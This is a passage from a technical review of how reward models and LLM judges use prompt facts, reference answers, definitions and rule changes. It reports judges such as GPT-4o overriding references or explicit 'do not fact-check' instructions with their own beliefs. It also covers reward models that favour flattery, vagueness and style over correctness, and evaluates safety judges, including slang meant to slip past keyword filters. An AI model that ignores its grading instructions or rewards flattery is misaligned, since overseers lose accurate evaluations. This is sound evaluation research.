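Adding a fact to the prompt can't change the prompt-free margin, so any difference between the test results with and without the fact must come from the prompt-related part.

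Mao and colleagues' random-prompt test suggests that only a small part of the score depended on the prompt in the public reward model they examined. However, they ran the test on pairs the model had seen in training, and the model may have partly memorised which answer in each pair was better. Its margins on new answers could depend more on the prompt.

### Retraining to reduce the prompt-free part

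Mao and colleagues also used the split to choose which pairs to train on. At each step, their method estimates the prompt-free margin of every pair in a batch. It updates the model on pairs where this margin is small or negative and puts the others back for possible use later. They reason that if the chosen answer already scores higher for reasons unrelated to the prompt, more training on that pair is likely to strengthen that preference.

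They first tried this on a dataset built so that the chosen answer was the longer one in 80% of pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark that tests whether reward models rank the better answer first, rose from 50.6% with ordinary training to 55.8%. On 300,000 records from a standard preference dataset, accuracy rose more, from 72% to 82% for a reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 66% to 75% for one built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

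Another of their experiments comes close to a test of stated facts. They copied some records, added a sentence to the prompt asking for the longest or the shortest possible answer, and swapped the labels to match. Because the two answers stayed the same while the added sentence changed which was better, these repeated pairs should force a model to use the prompt.

After ordinary training on data with added conflicting pairs, the model had a strong prompt-free preference for the answers that raters had originally rejected. Its RewardBench accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained only on the original records. The new method recovered most of the loss, reaching 51.6%. Adding conflicting pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn when each preference applies. The added sentences were also instructions about length, which are much easier to check than facts.

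### Giving an answer the wrong prompt

Random prompts are an imprecise way to study margins. Most of them have nothing to do with either answer, and this mismatch could lower both of a reward model's scores equally, leaving the margin unchanged. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) examined the scores themselves in *Poolwise* and found that they depend heavily on the prompt.

Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. Each model scored every answer with the prompt it was written for and with four other prompts drawn at random from the dataset. Depending on the model, 88–99% of answers scored highest with their own prompt, compared with 20% expected by chance. A wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average.

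Some prompts might raise the score of any answer, so the researchers repeated the comparison with one stock reply in place of the real answers. The original prompt then won only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The models were therefore responding to the match between prompt and answer. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in scores.

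Scores still fell by 1.1 to 2.5 standard deviations with harder substitutions, where a language model wrote related prompts that asked for something else. For two of the six models, part of this drop remained with the stock reply, so not all of it came from a mismatch between the prompt and the answer. In a separate check on seventeen models, deleting the earlier turns of a conversation changed the final answer's score by 0.6 to 1.1 standard deviations. This matters for stated facts because users often mention them several messages before the question.

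These results rule out the possibility that the models tested ignore the prompt entirely, but they are compatible with what Mao and colleagues found. Suppose two answers score 5 and 3 under their own prompt, and −3 and −5 under an unrelated one. Each score has fallen by 8 points, which *Poolwise* would detect, but the margin between them, which the random-prompt test measures, is still 2. A model can use the prompt to decide whether an answer is on topic and then rank the on-topic answers by style. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note the same difference between the two kinds of test.

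Raising or lowering the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount leaves the margins between them unchanged, so it has no effect on best-of-N or on the idealised trained policy. It does affect which answers a developer keeps when filtering data for the highest scores across many prompts, the use *Poolwise* was designed to evaluate.

### Removing or altering a maths problem

Maths problems allow more precise changes, because a single number can determine whether a solution is right or wrong. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used reward models trained to predict whether a solution is correct, rather than which answer people prefer. The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each problem and measured how far the score moved, up or down, after they changed the input.

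The researchers removed the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. In other versions, they paired the solution with a different question or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Among the deletions, keeping only the final answer changed them most, and removing the second half of the solution often mattered more than removing the first. Among the changes to the question, random numbers had the largest effect, especially on grade-school word problems.

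Xu and colleagues then checked whether the reward models could still pick good solutions. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across four maths benchmarks. The two columns use different solvers and reward models.

| Input to the reward model | 7-billion-parameter solver, best of 16 | 1-billion-parameter solver, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Everything intact | 66.5 | 35.2 |
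| Question removed | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of solution removed | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Second half of solution removed | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Question replaced by another | 65.4 | 24.0 |

The smaller solver is more informative, because selection improved the larger one by only about 2 points even with the correct question. When the reward model scored the smaller solver's answers without the question, selection still produced roughly 70% of the usual gain. When it scored them with the wrong question, the results were slightly worse than with no selection.

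Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent and complete, and don't really understand the problem. The results support part of this. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so removing the question removes less information than it seems to, and a reward model can still catch bad arithmetic. But the sensitivity to changed numbers isn't clearly a fault. When the numbers in a question change, the original solution is normally wrong, so a good grader should change its score a lot.

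The wrong-question result is also strong evidence that these models use the question when it is given. A model that ignored the question would have picked the same solutions in every version that left the solutions unchanged. A better test of understanding would use solutions that misread the question at the start and then reason correctly from that mistake, because a model could find the error only by checking the solution against the question.

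### Evidence that scores reflect facts

Facts that a reward model learned in training can affect its scores too. The factuality part of *RewardBench 2* has 475 questions from real chatbot users, each with four answers to choose from, so picking at random would score 25%. In the published results, the best conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, scored 84.6%, and the best LLM judge scored 87.2%. Several other strong reward models scored between 69% and 80%.

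Factual errors lower scores fairly reliably. A little over half of the items use planted errors, which are easier to catch than natural ones. The researchers don't establish why, but one of their examples suggests that planted errors can sound odd even to someone who doesn't know the subject. In that example, an answer about cricket refers to a "bat-smacking bonus". A language model produced the natural errors while attempting to answer correctly, so that model probably rated them as plausible. A reward model built from a similar language model may well do the same.

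The benchmark could also overstate how well reward models catch such errors. If both language models that checked the labels missed an error, the wrong answer could be labeled correct. The procedure is therefore least able to correctly label natural errors that most language models share.

Reward models trained for the benchmark also show that knowledge in the weights isn't enough for a high factuality score. They were built from five language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on two preference datasets, Skywork and Tulu. With every starting model, the best reward model trained on the Skywork data scored 9 to 13 points lower on factuality than the best trained on the Tulu data. The starting knowledge was the same, so the preference data must have affected how much of it the scores reflected.

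This fits the explanation that other features outweigh the facts, but some of the advantage may come from agreeing with GPT-4o, which supplied the preferences in the Tulu data and helped label the benchmark. Knowledge still makes a difference, since moving from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one raised factuality from 74.3% to 81.3% when both datasets were combined.

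Scores taken partway through an answer can show which words matter, as in the example where the score jumped at "Rome". But a reward model usually needs special training before its scores can be read this way. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* reports that ordinary reward models, shown only the first half of each answer, picked the better one 48–60% of the time. The paper's method adds terms to the loss that pull the score at each point towards the next score and the final one. This raised the figure to between 58% and 89%, depending on the model, and barely changed accuracy on complete answers.

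One of these specially trained models scored a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. When the list had 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at the mistake and partly recovered over the later numbers, which were correct. The score also fell when a correct list continued to an eleventh number. That number was correct, but the user had asked for only ten, so the drop probably reflects the prompt. These single examples show that a score can respond to a specific error, but not how often it does.

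### What competes with the facts

If a reward model's score reflects a fact but also depends heavily on style, a well-presented false answer can still win. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured five such influences: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each one, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then rewrote the results to undo the exaggeration, so that both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature.

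Four reward models and three LLM judges compared the versions, and three people judged each pair. The models chose the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time overall, including 89.5% of the time for lists and 60.1% for length. People liked the lists too, so the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

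Bharadwaj and colleagues define a vague answer as one that makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, and suggest that raters may penalise such answers less because they are harder to prove wrong. If so, a reward model could learn to prefer an answer that avoids naming the head of an agency over one that names the right person. A stated fact would then change the ranking only if it outweighed that preference.

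The training data for the four reward models contained some of these preferences in weaker form. When only one of two answers used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The models seem to have learned strong preferences from modest patterns in the data, which can easily happen when the loss doesn't require them to use the prompt.

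To weaken these rules, the researchers created counterfactual training pairs. They took records in which neither answer showed a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and kept the chosen answer as the winner. Further training on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones, cut average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and left overall RewardBench accuracy almost unchanged. Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points.

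The improvement for length was only 3.4 points, and disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user. The reward models had not favoured these last two features more than people did, so the new pairs made the models favour them too little. A developer would need to compare each of a model's preferences with human choices before trying to reduce it.

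These pairs teach a model to give less weight to style, which should let facts count for more, but they don't teach it to use a stated fact. The natural way to teach that would be to keep the same two answers, change the fact in the prompt and reverse the label, much as Mao and colleagues did with instructions about length.

### Whether a "correctness" score measures correctness

Some reward models produce several scores, one for each quality that annotators rated. ArmoRM, an openly released model, has separate outputs, called heads, for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A developer who cares about facts can't assume that the correctness head tracks them, because a head learns to predict the numbers that annotators entered under its label. If annotators gave confident mistakes high marks for correctness, the head will tend to do the same.

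Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results show that the name of ArmoRM's helpfulness head is misleading. About half of the variation in the head's scores is between prompts, but people's average helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 hardly differ from one prompt to another, so the head must be responding to something besides rated helpfulness. Across the six reward models in the study, all five of the dataset's human ratings together, including correctness, explained only 31–42% of the variation in scores between answers to the same prompt. Some of the rest is probably noise in the ratings.

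The choice of output also affects how much the prompt seems to matter. A wrong prompt lowered ArmoRM's helpfulness score by 3.6 standard deviations but its combined score by only 2.3. None of these results measures the correctness head directly, which would require running the with-and-without test on that head alone.

### What prompt tests cannot show about facts

A reward model that tracks facts can still have a large prompt-free margin. "Rome is the capital of Italy" is true and "Milan is the capital of Italy" is false, whatever the user asked. A reward model that knows this should prefer the first sentence under almost any prompt, and Mao and colleagues' method would count that preference as prompt-free. Their training procedure would also tend to postpone such pairs, although its higher benchmark accuracy suggests that this didn't do much harm overall.

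A reward model's scores can depend strongly on the prompt even if the model doesn't use the facts in it. Swapping the whole prompt usually changes the topic, while stating a fact may change only a single clause. In the agency example, both answers are on topic with or without the announcement. A reward model could pass every test in *Poolwise* by recognising that an answer is about the right agency, and still score the old head's name higher.

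These experiments also give almost no information about disbelief, where what a model learned in training overrides a fact in its input. The changed numbers in the maths problems contradicted the solution, but not anything the reward model had learned about the world. Testing for disbelief requires statements that contradict what the model has learned, such as the reference answers that Lee and colleagues gave to LLM judges.

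## Judges given a reference answer that contradicts their training

An LLM judge given a reference answer only has to decide whether the answer it is grading agrees with that reference. Yet most of the thirteen judges that Lee and colleagues tested became much less accurate when the reference contradicted their training.

### One question and four gradings

Each test item starts with a question and its reference answer from a public dataset. One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, and its reference answer is Gianluigi Buffon. The researchers replaced the reference answers with wrong ones in two ways. A random swap uses an answer of the same type from another question in the dataset, here Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, here Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The researchers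 kept a plausible swap only if none of the thirteen judges rated it correct.

GPT-4o wrote one response giving the original answer and another giving the swapped one. Each judge graded both responses under both references, using a widely used grading prompt from OpenAI. For a random swap, the goalkeeper question produces these four gradings:

| Reference | Answer being graded | Verdict that follows the reference | Verdict from memory alone |
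|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct | Correct |
| Buffon | Joyce John II | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Joyce John II | Correct | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Buffon | Incorrect | Correct |

A judge that knows who won can get the top two rows right without reading the reference. Only the bottom two rows show whether it uses what it reads. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy separately for each reference and subtract:

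$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{original}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{swapped}}.$$

A judge that always follows the reference scores 100% with both the correct and the swapped reference, so its gap is 0. A judge that ignores the reference and grades every answer by the true facts scores 100% with the correct reference and 0% with the swapped one, a gap of 100 points. A judge that marks every answer wrong when the reference is false scores 50% with the swapped reference, because half of those answers should be marked wrong.

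### Results for the thirteen judges

The questions came from four datasets. NQ-Open has questions people typed into a search engine, PopQA has questions about people and creative works, and SciQ has science exam questions. FreshQA includes questions about facts that change over time. The researchers used about 1,000 questions from each of the first three and 452 from FreshQA. The table gives the gap in percentage points under random swaps.

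| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 48.0 | 19.5 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.6 | 41.1 | 13.6 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.3 | 15.0 | 23.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 30.4 | 49.3 | 11.2 | 24.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 7.3 | 16.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 11.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 14.6 | 40.0 | 3.4 | 10.5 |
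| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The gaps were much smaller when the swapped reference answers were plausible. GPT-4o's gap on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 48.7 points to 22.0. On the other datasets, every judge except GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a gap of less than 6 points.

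Lee and colleagues suggest that PopQA's gaps are small because most of its questions ask "who", so a swapped answer still makes sense. SciQ asks about settled science, which judges know well. The swapping method may also have contributed. The researchers matched answers by categories such as person, place and date, but many science answers are ordinary nouns that fit none of these, so a random swap in SciQ is probably more likely to produce nonsense than one in PopQA.

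### Size and reasoning

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity doesn't remove the problem, and their figures mostly support this for model size alone. Going from 4 to 30 billion parameters raised the ordinary Qwen-3 model's gap on SciQ from 44.3 to 49.3 points. The largest Qwen-2.5 judge did worse than the smallest on SciQ but better on PopQA. Among judges not specially trained to reason, only the two Llama-3.1 models improve consistently with size, and only modestly.

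Reasoning made a larger difference. The reasoning versions of Qwen-3, which work through a problem at length before answering, had smaller gaps than the ordinary versions on every dataset. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the gap on SciQ fell from 49.3 points to 13.8. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it fell only to 40.0, so size did help among the judges that reasoned. GPT-5, which also reasons before answering, never had a gap above 3 points under random swaps.

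The claim about capacity mostly holds if capacity means parameter count, but the most capable judge in the study had almost no gap. Reasoning may not be the only cause, because Qwen's reasoning models were trained differently from its ordinary ones, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways.

### Which verdicts were wrong

When the reference is swapped, a judge can wrongly reject the answer that matches the reference or wrongly accept the true answer. The gap doesn't distinguish these two mistakes, so the next table separates them for random swaps on SciQ. A judge that always followed the reference would have 100% in the third column and 0% in the last.

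| Judge | Accuracy under swapped reference | Accepted the matching answer | Accepted the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.8% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3% | 15% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 35.1% | 47% | 77% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 58.3% | 93% | 76% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 85.2% | 94% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 99% | 8% |

GPT-4o usually rejected both the true answer and the answer that matched the false reference. On the goalkeeper question, that would mean rejecting Buffon because his name doesn't match the reference and Joyce John II because he didn't win. GPT-4o can't have been ignoring the reference, because it accepted the true answer over 95% of the time when the reference was also true. It graded roughly as if an answer had to be true and match the reference.

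Lee and colleagues describe judges as disregarding the reference, which fits Qwen-2.5-72B better, since it accepted the true answer more often than the one that matched the reference. The small Qwen-3 reasoning model made the opposite mistake from GPT-4o by usually accepting both answers, as if either truth or a match were enough. The ordinary model of the same size had a similar gap between acceptance rates on SciQ, but it accepted the matching answer only 18% of the time and the true one 9%.

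A judge can also have a small gap and still grade poorly with both references. With plausible swaps on SciQ, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 64.0%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 98.7% to 82.3%. Llama's gap is smaller, but GPT-4.1 graded more accurately with either reference. Even with the true reference, Llama accepted the plausible wrong answer more than half the time.

### Whether prior beliefs cause the failure

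Accuracy hardly changed when Lee and colleagues used a judge's own answer as the new reference. They take this as evidence that prior beliefs cause the failure. But if beliefs always overrode references, accuracy should have risen sharply, because only the original reference in this test contradicted the judge's belief.

Weakly held beliefs would explain why the failure didn't occur. In one example, the dataset's word for the separation of church and state was "separationism" and GPT-4o's was "secularism". Someone who preferred one of these words could easily grade answers using the other as the reference. The result therefore suggests that disagreement alone isn't enough to cause the failure, and that the judge has to be fairly sure the reference is wrong.

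Other comparisons support this. In one, the researchers replaced people's names with either very famous or very obscure ones, so that the reference for the goalkeeper question became Elizabeth II or Izumi Iimura. The famous names produced larger gaps for every judge on both datasets tested. A judge's training covers Elizabeth II well enough to rule her out as a World Cup goalkeeper, but it may have included nothing about Izumi Iimura.

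In FreshQA, gaps were smallest for facts that change quickly and larger for facts that never change. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges have weaker beliefs about changing facts and so defer more to the reference. The groups contain different questions, so other differences between them could contribute. If this explanation is right, it is encouraging for ordinary grading, because a correct reference is most likely to contradict a judge's training when the fact has recently changed.

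GPT-4o's written reasoning gives more direct evidence. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which GPT-4o graded correctly under the standard prompt but incorrectly when told to reason step by step. In all 50, it used its own knowledge to override the reference. In one case, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference answer was Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the answer matched the reference, then marked it incorrect because the enemy should be Shere Khan. The researchers picked these cases because GPT-4o had failed, so the sample doesn't show how often it overrides the reference.

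### What changing the prompt achieved

The simplest remedy is to instruct the judge to grade by the reference even if it differs from the judge's training. With GPT-4o, this instruction reduced the gap under random swaps from 37.3 to 22.5 points on NQ-Open and from 48.7 to 34.1 on SciQ. It made little difference under plausible swaps.

Worked examples of correct grading under swapped references, including the goalkeeper question with Joyce John II as its reference, helped even less. GPT-4o's gap under random swaps changed only slightly, and its gap under plausible swaps grew on all four datasets.

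Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap on every dataset under plausible swaps, for example from 10.9 to 2.3 points on PopQA. It increased the gap on three of the four datasets under random swaps, including from 48.7 to 66.2 points on SciQ. A majority vote over several rounds of reasoning left the SciQ gap at 65.4 points.

Lee and colleagues think reasoning makes a judge rely more on its own beliefs when the conflict is large. The Mowgli case fits this, since writing out the reasoning let GPT-4o state the real answer before reaching a verdict. But the reasoning versions of Qwen-3 did much better under the same random swaps. GPT-4o's prompt limited it to five bullet points, while the Qwen models had been trained to reason at length. The experiment doesn't show whether this explains the different results.

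Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples where the right grade requires overriding a belief, but they didn't try it.

### The judge experiment in *Task Matters*

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) also looked at a judge whose knowledge conflicts with its materials. Their judge, GPT-4o, compared 50 free-text answers with reference answers and marked each as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Two people graded the same answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person.

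In some of the disagreements, GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge. For a question about whether a toothache can be treated at home, the reference answer was "Yes". The answer being judged matched it, but repeated advice from an absurd source document to polish away decay with sandpaper and put motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was harmful, although the prompt told it not to fact-check.

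This is weaker evidence than the swap experiment. In the toothache case, GPT-4o probably disagreed only with the rest of the answer, not with the reference. Kappa also counts every kind of disagreement, and nobody changed the references to see which verdicts would change. With only 50 answers, the difference between 0.79 and 0.90 is fairly uncertain.

Sun and colleagues warn that stronger models may make the problem worse, partly because GPT-5.2 had the steepest fall in accuracy under conflict. GPT-5.2 was answering multiple-choice questions rather than acting as a judge, so its result doesn't necessarily contradict GPT-5's tiny gap. The prompt included a document and told the model to ignore it and use its own knowledge. Accuracy was 89.2% when the document agreed with the model's prior belief and 33.7% when the document plausibly contradicted it. This 55.5-point fall was only a little larger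 than the 51-point fall for Qwen2.5-14B, a much weaker model.

GPT-5.2 therefore failed by following the text when it should have relied on memory, which is the opposite of how judges fail the swap test. A model that always followed its prompt would do badly on GPT-5.2's task and perfectly on the swap test, so the steep fall doesn't suggest that GPT-5.2 would disregard a reference answer.

Another of the paper's tasks is closer to grading against a reference, because its instructions were to answer only from the document. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the document was implausible than when it agreed with the model's beliefs. Two smaller models had larger drops, including about 46 points for Qwen2.5-14B, but GPT-5.2's drop still gives some reason to doubt that newer models always follow what they are given. A judge has an easier task, though, because it only has to compare a short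 answer with a short reference.

### Tests of later models

Most tests of models newer than GPT-5 (August 2025) differ from the swap experiment in some important way. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false statement before each of 450 PopQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the statement, these figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. As in the test with famous names, popularity mattered, and models that had already answered were less likely to give up their answer if the question was about a well-known subject.

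These models were answering questions rather than grading, and PopQA was also the dataset on which Lee's judges had the smallest gaps. But the effect of committing to an answer could help explain why step-by-step reasoning hurt GPT-4o, since a judge that first works out its own answer is in a similar position.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match. Its judges check the values that an AI agent enters when it uses a software tool, such as the ID of a car to rent. In references that named the right value, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one and changed nothing else. On two benchmarks, the four judges accepted right values 15 to 57 percentage points less often after the change, and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often.

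Most of these judges were small or specialised, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues didn't test general-purpose frontier models. The judges probably followed the false references because nothing they had learned in training contradicted them, since no model learns a particular rental car's ID. On a third benchmark, where the researchers had generated the wrong values by rule instead of collecting real mistakes, the judges accepted far fewer of them.

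Few references in ordinary grading are absurd. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, and a manual check of 30 verdicts found one error, in which the judge had set the reference aside. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" and the graded answer was that the two characters have no names. The researchers thought this correctly answered a more obvious reading of the question than the one behind the reference, so a person might well have given the same verdict.

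### Whether a judge should accept a false reference

The main objection to the swap experiment is that it penalises judges for being right. Joyce John II did not win the award, so a judge that rejects his name fails to follow its instructions but doesn't accept a false answer. Lee and colleagues reply that they needed false references to create a controlled conflict, and that a judge's role in reference-based grading is to apply the reference even when it contradicts the judge's training.

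With randomly swapped references, GPT-4o rejected the true answer 92% of the time on NQ-Open and 85% on SciQ, whereas a judge that kept to the truth would have accepted it whatever the reference said. GPT-4o therefore usually followed neither the reference nor the truth. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to following the truth on SciQ, but it still accepted nearly half of the false answers.

Some resistance to the reference could still be useful, because real references contain mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a contract-review system in which a software bug had labelled a faulty agreement as compliant. The AI agent under test correctly reported that the agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the judge followed the incorrect label and marked the agent wrong.

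Following the reference answer makes the most sense when each question has one right answer and the reference is more reliable than the judge. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters on numerical questions about solar cells. Without the reference answers, neither could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Following the reference also makes sense in tests that deliberately use invented facts, where the judge's own knowledge is irrelevant.

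Giving a judge a reference answer works badly when the reference is only one of many acceptable answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge looked for false statements in summaries of articles. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on true and false sentences, was 0.77 with only the article and about 0.62 with a reference summary as well. The judge flagged true sentences because the reference summary didn't mention them.

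References for factual questions can be incomplete in the same way. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that grading 624 answers against references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. On 26 correct answers that this grading had rejected, judges with only the references averaged scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts averaged 0.65 to 0.78. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

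A developer who isn't sure the references are correct could ask the judge separately whether the answer matches the reference and whether the reference looks wrong. The grade would depend only on the match, and a person could check the references that the judge flags.

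## Judges given new information, changed rules or superseded documents

A swapped reference answer contradicts what a judge learned in training. Developers usually add more ordinary information to a judge's prompt, such as the meaning of a new word, a change to the grading rule or a list of documents still in force. Judges often fail to use these additions too, but in some tests they rely on them so heavily that they miss evidence elsewhere in the prompt.

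### Context-sensitivity and steerability

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that label requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. If a request uses "alky", an invented word for alcohol that gets past keyword filters, the judge may need a definition of the word. It also needs a rule on whether requests about alcohol are allowed, which varies between countries.

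The researchers measure the response to each separately. Context-sensitivity is the share of a judge's verdicts that change when they add background information, and steerability is the share that change when they replace the rule:

$$\text{Sens}_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{f_j(x_i\oplus c_i\mid s)\neq f_j(x_i\mid s)\},\qquad \text{Steer}_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{f_j(x_i\mid s')\neq f_j(x_i\mid s)\}.$$

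Here $f_j(x_i \mid s)$ is judge $j$'s verdict on request $x_i$ under rule $s$, $c_i$ is the added information and $s'$ is the new rule. The term in braces counts as 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 otherwise.

High sensitivity isn't always good. A judge that already interprets "alky" correctly should give the same verdict with or without the definition, so a perfect judge could have a sensitivity of zero. The researchers therefore also report accuracy and F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unsafe requests a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

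The researchers explain both measures as updates from prior beliefs. A judge has one prior belief about what a request means and another, probably from later safety training, about which content is unsafe. Added information is evidence about the meaning, and a new rule is evidence about the label. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the earlier odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. In an invented example, a definition multiplies the odds that a request is about alcohol by 9. A judge that starts at 40% moves to 86%, but a judge that starts at 2%, perhaps because it reads the word as a surname, reaches only 16%. The researchers didn't measure the judges' beliefs directly.

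### Definitions of new terms

Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges, ten of them general-purpose models and three built for safety grading. One dataset has 194 English requests that mention slang or events after July 2024, which is close to the training cutoff of many judges. Another has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, about half of which require local knowledge. Annotators wrote short explanations of the unfamiliar terms. The judges graded each request without an explanation, with the correct explanation, and with one written for a different request.

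On the English requests, the right explanation raised F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. The gain was 0.09 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. With explanations, some older and smaller judges performed about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so a developer can partly make up for outdated training by adding a few sentences to the prompt. In the other four languages, the explanations did not consistently help, probably because the judges already knew most of the local terms. Explanations written for other requests had little effect on F1 in either dataset.

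The judges also changed about twice as many verdicts on the new terms as on the multilingual requests, and more on requests containing words that are rare in web text. Both results are consistent with weak prior beliefs being easier to change. But word frequency is a rough guide to what a judge knows, because common words acquire new meanings. An explanation of "learn Chinese", a recent taunt aimed at underperforming athletes, changed no verdicts. Alloula and colleagues suggest that the phrase looked ordinary enough for the judges to keep their first reading. The request also seems harmless under either meaning, so the original verdicts may already have been correct.

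Some of the changed verdicts may reflect instability. The judges that changed their verdicts most often after a relevant explanation also tended to change them most often after an irrelevant one. The rise in F1 is better evidence that the judges used the definitions.

### Changing the rule

Under the original rule, a request was unsafe if it contained serious content in one of five categories, including misinformation, self-harm and hate. Neutral information on the same subjects was safe. When the researchers deleted this rule from the prompt, average accuracy hardly changed. The judges could evidently apply something close to it from their training, so a test with an ordinary safety rule can't show whether a judge uses the rule in its prompt.

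The researchers then tried two altered rules. One made all self-harm content safe and all sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of the five categories unsafe, including a request for self-harm resources. On the multilingual requests, the judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts, although the new rules required changing more than 15%. Their accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points.

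To check whether the judges could follow unusual rules, the researchers wrote one under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most judges scored above 95% on harmless texts about sport and other subjects, but two of the safety-specific judges did much worse. Most judges also followed the rule when given harmful requests, marking them as safe, but the Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya got 15–45% of those requests wrong. Judges that guard a product may be designed to resist such a rule.

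The sports result fits poorly with the simplest version of the prior-belief account. If a firm belief about harmful content stopped judges from adopting a modest change, it should also have stopped them from calling that content safe under an absurd rule. Perhaps the absurd rule makes it obvious that "unsafe" has a special meaning, while a small edit to a familiar policy is easy to miss.

In another test, the researchers asked judges to sort requests into categories 1 and 2, with the same boundaries but no mention of safety at all, and steerability more than doubled. Accuracy under the altered rules improved in eight of ten comparisons. On the multilingual requests, for example, balanced accuracy under the first altered rule rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. But changing more verdicts did not always make judges more accurate. When they graded the chatbot's answers in that dataset under the stricter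 rule, balanced accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about what guessing would achieve.

The neutral prompt also stated the rule more directly, listing what belonged in each category under every topic, while the safety prompt required judges to work out a severity level first. Clearer wording may therefore explain some of the improvement. Both prompts gave similar accuracy under the original rule, but judges could apply that rule from memory, so this doesn't rule out an effect of wording.

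### Citations of documents no longer in force

An answer can quote a regulation accurately and still be wrong because a newer regulation has replaced it. Shah and colleagues tested whether judges notice this, using 48 replacements among RFCs, the numbered documents that set out internet standards. Each question asks which document specifies a subject on a given date. The researchers built four kinds of answer:

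| Document cited | Date in the question | Is the citation right? |
|---|---|---|
| One that a newer document replaced | After the replacement | No |
| The newer document | After the replacement | Yes |
| The same replaced document | Before the replacement | Yes |
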